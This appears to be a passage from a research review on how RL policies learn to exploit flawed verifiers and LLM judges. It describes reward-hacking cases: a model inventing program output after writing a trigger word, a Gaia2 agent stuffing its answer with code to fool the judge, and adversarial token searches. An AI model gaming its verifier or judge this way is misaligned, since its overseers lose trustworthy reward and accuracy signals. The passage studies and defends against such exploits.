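A policy learns to exploit its verifier when some of its outputs already trigger false positives and such outputs earn reward more reliably than trying to solve the problem. The false-positive rate before training is a poor guide to this risk, because the policy can raise that rate by changing what it writes.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

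A verifier's random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, because no way of writing a wrong answer makes it more likely to be accepted. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the response, such as a format, a word or a nearly correct answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

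Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every response containing the word "python", and the policy uses that word in 1% of its responses. The false-positive rate is about 1% and J is about 0.99. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the verifier accepts every response and J falls to zero, although the verifier hasn't changed.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact verifier is easy to write for such sums, so the team could plant errors in the reward while the exact verifier tracked the policy's true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 questions per step. The table shows how many responses to 500 new questions were correct (in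 %):

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
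| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the format error mostly caused a delay, with accuracy lagging behind the exact verifier's run but ending close to it. The policy could avoid the format error by writing its answers differently. Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors hardly affect the final result, but OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. A longer run might have closed that gap.

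Both the tolerance for near misses and the word "Certainly" produced a plateau, in which accuracy rises and then stalls well below the level it could reach. With the tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Responses in the same group then almost always had the same reward, which left the algorithm little to learn from. Part of the 64.3% accuracy may reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic, because sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly alone raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

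The word "python" caused a collapse, with accuracy eventually falling almost to zero. The results were similar across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

### Why one word was worse than another

The difference lies in what the policy writes along with the word. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the policy opened with it and then solved the problem much as before, but when "python" did, the policy wrote a short program and made up its output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it reported −33.054.

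The team measures this with the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from the exact verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage under the exact verifier. C is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be correct more often than others, and negative if they tend to be wrong. The team then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four examples show the range of outcomes:

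| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign for accuracy, but it was less common and became rarer as the policy learned to solve the sums. The two phrases with positive conditional advantages became more common along with correct solutions until the reward stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

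Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The four examples don't fit this well. "To the result" has the largest product in absolute terms, 0.033 compared with 0.017 for "reason step by", but did far less damage than "reason step by". Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which works better. A common trigger usually spreads, and the sign of its conditional advantage then indicates whether to expect a plateau or a collapse. A rare trigger spreads mainly if it tends to accompany correct answers.

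Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but C uses the exact verifier's rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that correct answers always earn a reward, so once the policy solves more than half the problems, a made-up answer with the trigger earns less reward on average than an ordinary attempt.

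The same loophole can badly harm one policy and leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But it did collapse when the verifier accepted near misses, except at a tolerance of 0.01%, where it plateaued instead. The cascade that Xin audited uses the same tolerance. The tolerance probably matters more for long decimals, where near misses are common, than for small whole numbers.

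A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. The team halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors only above or only below the right answer. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but OLMo3-7B ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards consistently pushed its answers in one direction.

False negatives were less harmful, even in an extreme test where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic after a long delay, though either habit would be undesirable in a finished model.

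### How much does a trusted verifier help?

Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the flawed verifier and the exact one. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier once every 10 steps was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With "python", this only slowed the collapse a little, but using the exact verifier every second step prevented it.

In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with a correct solution. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so nearly all of the policy's learning came from the steps that used the exact verifier. A developer who can run a trusted verifier for half the steps may therefore do better to use it alone for a shorter run. Finding and blocking the trigger would take even fewer resources.

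### Which loophole does a policy find first?

A real judge may have many loopholes, and the policy doesn't necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu and colleagues predict the order in which patterns are exploited from each pattern's exposure, which is how often the starting policy writes it times how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts one text 85% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the policy writes the first once in 100,000 responses and the second once in 1,000. The second has about 12 times the exposure, so the policy should exploit it first.

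To test this, the team added such patterns to a policy's fine-tuning data in different amounts and ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In six more runs with two patterns each, exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin.

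Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, because GRPO gives an accepted response the largest advantage when the judge rejects the rest of the group.

Exposure is the most practical predictor so far, because a developer can measure it before training by sampling from the policy and running the judge, but it covers only patterns that someone thought to look for. The team also made the patterns much more common than usual. The patterns made up at least 3% of the fine-tuning data in the two-pattern runs, while the unmodified model in the earlier search wrote trivial text in about 0.01% of its responses. The policies that learned to write "{" and "Thought Process:" did so without this increase, so low exposure doesn't make a judge safe over a long run.

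Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of judge-fooling text in which the policy collapsed in only 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) therefore add a short pilot run to their audit of the verifier. They degraded an exact verifier in seven ways and report that the audit and pilot together predict which type of failure will follow.

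### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta for AI agents that work with simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks fixed values such as email IDs for an exact match and uses a language model to judge free text. In search tasks, only the agent's final message to the user counts.

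When the team used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, but it wrote template code with nested loops and conditions instead of a name. Such text led the judge to accept wrong answers. The team then added a second check on the message's style, using the same check for every task, and this stopped the exploit in later experiments.

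The fix takes little compute and works without a list of forbidden strings. But the report omits how often the judge accepted the code and how long the later runs lasted. A style check would also miss a trigger that reads like ordinary prose, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step."

Rule-based checkers can also have exploitable errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the submitted rule gives the right labels, so a policy can pass by listing each example's label instead of inferring a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker, which requires the rule to hold for an equivalent version of the task, kept the reward close to true performance.

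### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors make up a growing share of the rewarded responses. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, let g_C, g_E and g_R be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of that group. Then h grows exactly when

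$$(g_E - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_R) + h\,\lVert g_E - g_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is a side effect of learning to favor correct responses over rejected ones. It is positive if the same changes also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with h. Accepted errors can therefore become self-reinforcing, because training pushes harder towards them as their share of the rewards grows. A sufficiently negative first term can stop this.

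In a small simulation, the outcome depended on the starting value of h. When h started at 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning while the reward kept rising.

The team also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

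As noted earlier, the training record alone cannot reveal such errors. Here, the rewards would have been the same if copying the hint had been the right answer. The proof assumes that a monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A person who reads "{" and knows that it isn't a number has information that the monitor lacks.

Moya and colleagues check some of the responses the verifier accepts against the ground truth and adjust training to make the wrong ones less likely. They remove the part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in reward, which should shift probability from wrongly accepted responses to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

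Checking a quarter of the accepted responses is still too much work for people. If the verifier accepts half of a batch of 4,096 responses, they would have to check 512 per update. The test also began with an unusually severe problem, because the team had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct responses and incorrect ones that the verifier accepted.

### Errors that many questions share

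Whether an error spreads may also depend on how many questions it works for. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a verifier that also accepted certain wrong answers. They kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied the number of questions for which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer.

Before training, wrong answers held about 12.8% of the probability the model gave to rewarded answers. When each wrong answer earned reward on only one question, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. Final shares in this second case ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, so the result isn't clear evidence that the share grows. However, the share rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO with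 sampled responses.

This happens because all questions share the model's parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one question, the model becomes more likely to make the same error on every question, while a rejection makes it less likely to. When the team gave every question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error no longer mattered.

In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the correct one if the share of questions on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. This share is weighted toward questions on which the model is more likely to write that answer. For example, a wrong answer accepted on 60% of questions would become more common when the policy's pass rate is 30% and less common when it is 80%. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploit judges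 on hard questions. The comparison is only a rough guide because the analysis leaves out other effects of about the same size.

The team also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the verifier. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every question, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted for only one question each. At the standard learning rate, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared error than after the other repair. At a higher rate, the gap was 38 points. The reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the difference. Most of the 8-point gap also appeared in a model without shared parameters, so parameter sharing explains little of it.

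### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang provides the best evidence that persistent false positives can be nearly harmless. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 basic Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with five runs per condition. One condition used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used an extended set of about 105 per problem, which catches many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points on new problems would count as acceptable.

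The original tests inflated the training reward, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model on new problems, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on the estimated difference. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The 800-step runs also showed no growth, but they used two other small models, and only one of those comparisons was large enough to detect a modest increase.

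Training seems to have selected errors the models were already making. Zhang found that on 9 of the 11 problems where the same kind of wrong result kept earning rewards, the untrained models already produced it at least as often among the programs the original tests accepted. In groups where the tests accepted both correct and wrong programs, both got the same advantage, so nothing favored the wrong ones.

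The result has limits. Training improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little gain to lose, and a loss of 0.75 points would erase more than a quarter of it. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might discover programs that these never wrote. The leak was also smaller than it looks, because only 47.6% of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in those tests.

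Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that Zhang's errors didn't spread because each wrong program passes the tests for only one problem. They haven't tested this on real language models, and based on their own experiment, such errors should become rarer, whereas Zhang found that they persisted. If their explanation is right, an occasional wrong reference answer should be less dangerous than a judge that accepts "{" on most questions, even if both cause the same number of false positives at the start.

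Zhang could also predict where the rewards would be wrong. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards during training. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the errors. A developer with an answer verifier could make a similar prediction by sampling responses from the starting policy and having a stronger verifier recheck the accepted ones.

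## Does a better benchmark score lead to a better trained model?

A verifier with a very low benchmark score can make the policy worse, and verifiers with high scores usually improve it. But among verifiers that score well, the score only weakly predicts which one will train the best model. Few experiments have trained the same policy with several verifiers, and the two largest comparisons both used small Qwen models on mathematics.

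### One policy trained with five verifiers

In the most direct test, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, and changed only the verifier between runs. Every 10 steps they tested the policy on three mathematics problem sets (MATH-500, AMC23 and Minerva Math), with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the five verifiers' accuracy (%) on the team's benchmarks. J is calculated from the overall accuracy.

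| Verifier | VerifyBench (Yan et al.), overall | J | Numbers only | Expressions only | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 0.22 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 33.9 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 0.34 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 0.62 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 0.84 | 95.2 | 91.6 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8 | 0.90 | 97.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 |

Training with Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b as the verifier clearly improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers that scored 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, and those that scored 92% or more improved it. None of the five verifiers scored between 81% and 92%, so the test doesn't show at what score the harm begins. Yan and colleagues published the results as smoothed curves rather than a table of final scores, which makes the gains hard to compare with those in other papers.

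The harm from Qwen3-1.7B is surprising because its J on the ordinary benchmark is 0.62, and random errors at that level should slow learning, not reverse it. Perhaps the policy learned to trigger some of the errors, or Qwen3-1.7B was much less accurate on this policy's responses than on the benchmark. The second explanation is plausible because the training problems were difficult, and on VerifyBench-Hard Qwen3-1.7B scores 19 points lower than it would by rejecting every answer. In either case, its benchmark score of 81% overstated its value as a reward.

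The overall score can also be misleading because it averages over answer types that may be rare in the training set. Math-Verify's overall score of 67% is low mainly because it judges only 55% of multiple-choice items and 52% of short texts correctly. On numbers it beats Qwen3-1.7B, and on VerifyBench-Hard it beats Qwen3-4B. A developer who trains on mathematics should therefore start with the scores for numbers and expressions.

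The team ran a second test without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, five verifiers filtered them, and the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each verifier's accepted solutions. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on solutions accepted by gpt-oss-20b consistently outperformed the one trained on solutions accepted by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73% on the ordinary benchmark. The result is good evidence that verifier accuracy matters for filtering data. It doesn't test the main risk in reinforcement learning, that the policy learns to exploit the verifier, because the solutions were fixed in advance.

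### A wide range of scores and similar policies

*CompassVerifier* reports a similar experiment that trained the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Open-S1, another set of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows each verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench and the scores of the policy trained with it, averaged over 32 attempts per problem (all in %). Math-Verify's VerifierBench score comes from a later comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

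| Verifier during training | VerifierBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 | 12.9 |
| Math-Verify | 59.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 | 39.2 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 78.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 | 38.0 |
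| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 | 40.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 | 40.6 |

The best and worst verifiers on the benchmark also produced the best and worst policies, but the verifiers in between did not keep the same order. Su and colleagues' verifier is almost 15 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but the policy trained with it averaged 0.8 points lower. The five model-based verifiers' benchmark scores span 27 points, while their policies are within 2.6 points of each other.

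Some of this mismatch comes from the benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B helped select the disputed responses in VerifierBench, which lowered its score there, and most responses in training are easier to judge than those. Chance probably matters too. On AIME 2024, the policy trained with CompassVerifier-7B scored 1.4 points higher than the one trained with Qwen3-14B, a difference of about 13 of 960 attempts. The team reports one score per verifier and test, with no spread between repeated runs, so a gap of that size could easily disappear in a second run.

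The large gap between Math-Verify and the other verifiers is more convincing, but it depends on the training data. The team removed all problems with integer answers, which are the easiest for rules to match. This makes sense as a stress test, but it exaggerates how much a developer would gain by replacing rules on ordinary mathematics problems. The final grader doesn't explain the gap, because the team scored all the policies with Math-Verify, which should have favored the policy trained with it.

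### Thirty points of accuracy for less than one point of reward

xVerify's results show how little a higher score can bring. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the xVerify models get about 97% of VAR's test items right and Math-Verify gets 66%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

Most of the 31-point gap comes from items outside mathematics. Math-Verify gets only 54% of multiple-choice items and 30% of classification items right. On mathematics alone, it scores 86.7% and the xVerify models score between 94.6% and 96.6%, so the gap shrinks to 8 to 10 points.

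During training, the policy can learn to avoid some of a verifier's false negatives. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify. A benchmark counts each unboxed correct answer as a false negative, but many of these errors disappear in training as the policy learns to use the box. False positives, however, become more common if the policy learns to trigger them. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses will therefore tend to underrate strict verifiers and overrate lenient ones.

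Other comparisons with rules alone found gains of 2.3 points for Huang and colleagues' hybrid with an untrained model and 2.6 to 2.8 points for TinyV. In the *CompassVerifier* experiment, the model-based verifiers beat rules by 12 to 14 points. The difference probably has more to do with the training questions than with the verifiers, since the *CompassVerifier* experiment left out the answers that rules handle best, and TinyV's developers also chose questions that rules had trouble with. A developer could estimate the gain by measuring how many of the policy's correct answers the rules reject.

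### Do verifiers get worse as the policy gets better?

A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of responses, but the policy's responses change throughout training. If the policy's mistakes become harder to detect as it improves, the verifier's error rates will rise even though the verifier hasn't changed, which is known as verifier drift.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. In it, 15 models (GPT-4o and others with 2 to 72 billion parameters) solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged solutions from all 15. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the judges recognised slightly more of the correct ones but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught by a verifier fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the solutions got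 stronger, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. At that point J could be at most 0.17, even if the verifier accepted every correct solution.

This result may not carry over to verifiers that have a reference answer. The judges in this study had none, so they had to find the flaw in a solution themselves, and a strong model's wrong solution can be very convincing. A verifier with the reference answer 524,288 can reject 524,287 without judging the argument for it. The study also compared different models and did not follow one policy through training. A policy trained on a verifier's rewards may find that verifier's weaknesses faster than a stronger model would by chance, so drift during training could be worse than these figures suggest. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in reference-based verifiers as a hypothesis.

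Two other findings make the hypothesis more plausible. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers rejected more correct answers when stronger models had written the answers, even though the verifiers had the reference answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges that score medical answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend. Part of the growth may have occurred because the policy ran out of criteria it could still learn to meet. A list of criteria also leaves more room for interpretation than a reference answer.

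### Equal scores and opposite results

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-4B both score about 92% on VerifyBench (Yan et al.). Yan and colleagues' policy improved when trained with Qwen3-4B as the verifier, but in the run that used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the policy collapsed into outputting "Thought Process:". The two runs used different policies, questions and prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a score of 92% doesn't make a verifier safe to train against.

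The benchmark misses the difference because ordinary models rarely write such text. *ROC-n-Reroll* (2026) describes a related problem for systems that sample many answers and keep the ones a verifier accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, its theory shows that the accuracy such a system can reach depends on the verifier's performance at false-positive rates near zero, which small-scale measurements can't predict.

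Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier is a more controlled example. It was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from, but training with it produced a worse policy. Low accuracy is still a useful warning sign. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, the 4-billion-parameter verifier was less accurate than the 30-billion-parameter one, and training with it produced a much worse policy.

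### Gains without a verifier

Some policies improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. The random-reward experiment mentioned earlier, from *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2026), included Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its results on MATH-500 suggest that a useless verifier would produce about three quarters of the improvement a perfect one would. Results from useful verifiers would then differ by at most the remaining 7.7 points.

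Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping:** Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on large changes in probability strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps it on these problems.
- **Contamination:** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) argues that the model saw the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards brought stable gains.
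- **Model strength:** *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family as well. It attributes them to how strong the model already is.

The reconstruction test is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. It fits with Shao and colleagues' finding that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released. But contamination alone would not explain gains in other model families, unless those models had seen the questions too. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so more than one explanation could be right.

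Improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good. Differences between runs with the same policy are better evidence, because each run benefits equally from memorised questions or existing habits. Yan and colleagues' weak judges did harm despite any such benefit. In the *CompassVerifier* experiment, some of the rise from 12.9 to 40.6 may have needed no verifier, and a run with random rewards would have shown how much. The 2025 AIME isn't a clean test there because it took place before Qwen3 came out.

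This problem affects much of the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

### What researchers should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of verifier errors. These are the items that would help most in linking benchmark scores to training results, with the questions they would settle in the experiments above:

| What to report | What it would settle |
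|---|---|
| Both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training | Whether Qwen3-1.7B was already inaccurate on the training questions or became so |
| A trusted reward beside the training reward | Whether the policy is improving or exploiting the verifier |
| Runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone | How much of the gain depends on the verifier |
| Several runs, with both the final and the best checkpoint | Whether a gain of 0.8 points is more than chance |
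| More than one model family, and tests newer than the model | Whether the ranking of verifiers holds outside Qwen and without memorised questions |
| The verifier's version and extraction settings, and the grader used for the final tests | Whether the benchmark and the training run tested the same setup |

The protocol also includes results by category, because a policy can lose abilities that the main test doesn't measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Cai and colleagues in which training with uncorrected verifier errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Mathematics tests alone would not have shown this drop.

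Of these items, error rates on the policy's own responses would probably improve predictions most. Benchmark developers could approximate them by saving responses from several stages of training, with different policies and verifiers, and having people label a sample from each stage. They could then check whether a verifier's score on the late responses predicts the trained model's performance better than its score on the early ones. The most useful training experiment would compare several verifiers that score between 90% and 97%, since developers are likely to choose among those.

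### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. A program generates responses whose correctness is known in advance, such as a response with two contradictory final answers or one that gives the right value as a percentage. It submits each response to the verifier and to a stricter version of it, and logs both verdicts. A response that only the original verifier accepts points to a possible loophole.

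Ray first tested this on a deliberately crude mathematics checker that accepted a response if the first number in it was correct. It accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%. Adding a check for contradictions made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. Unlike an accuracy score, these steps show a developer which repair matters most.

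Ray also applied the method to a real checker, Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones. All 10 mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on the convention, since many developers would accept such a response if the value was clearly its answer. A stricter checker rejected all 10. Ray presents this as a tradeoff because the stricter checker could parse fewer formats, but in this small test it still accepted all 40 correct responses.

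Ray also had simple search programs choose response templates according to the reward. With the careless mathematics checker, one program reached an average reward of 0.97 although only 15% of its responses were correct. With the strict checker, reward and correctness matched. This shows that a search guided by reward can end up mostly exploiting a loophole. It does not show how fast a language model would find one, because Ray did not train a language model, the tasks were simple, and the search chose from a fixed pool of templates that included many exploits.

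A search can automatically generate the test texts for language-model judges. *AdvJudge-Zero*, the source of the judge-hardening experiment described earlier, searches the tokens that the judge is likely to write. Gupta and Joshi report that the resulting texts raised the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound because more realistic added tokens fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

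A fuzzer tests only the kinds of text that its developer or search method produces, so a clean result doesn't prove that a verifier is safe. Fuzzing is still worth running before training, since rule-based checkers need no GPU and a model-based verifier needs only a few thousand extra verdicts. A developer could first use benchmark scores to rule out inaccurate verifiers, then fuzz the rest and try the best two in short training runs while a trusted verifier checks a sample of the rewards.
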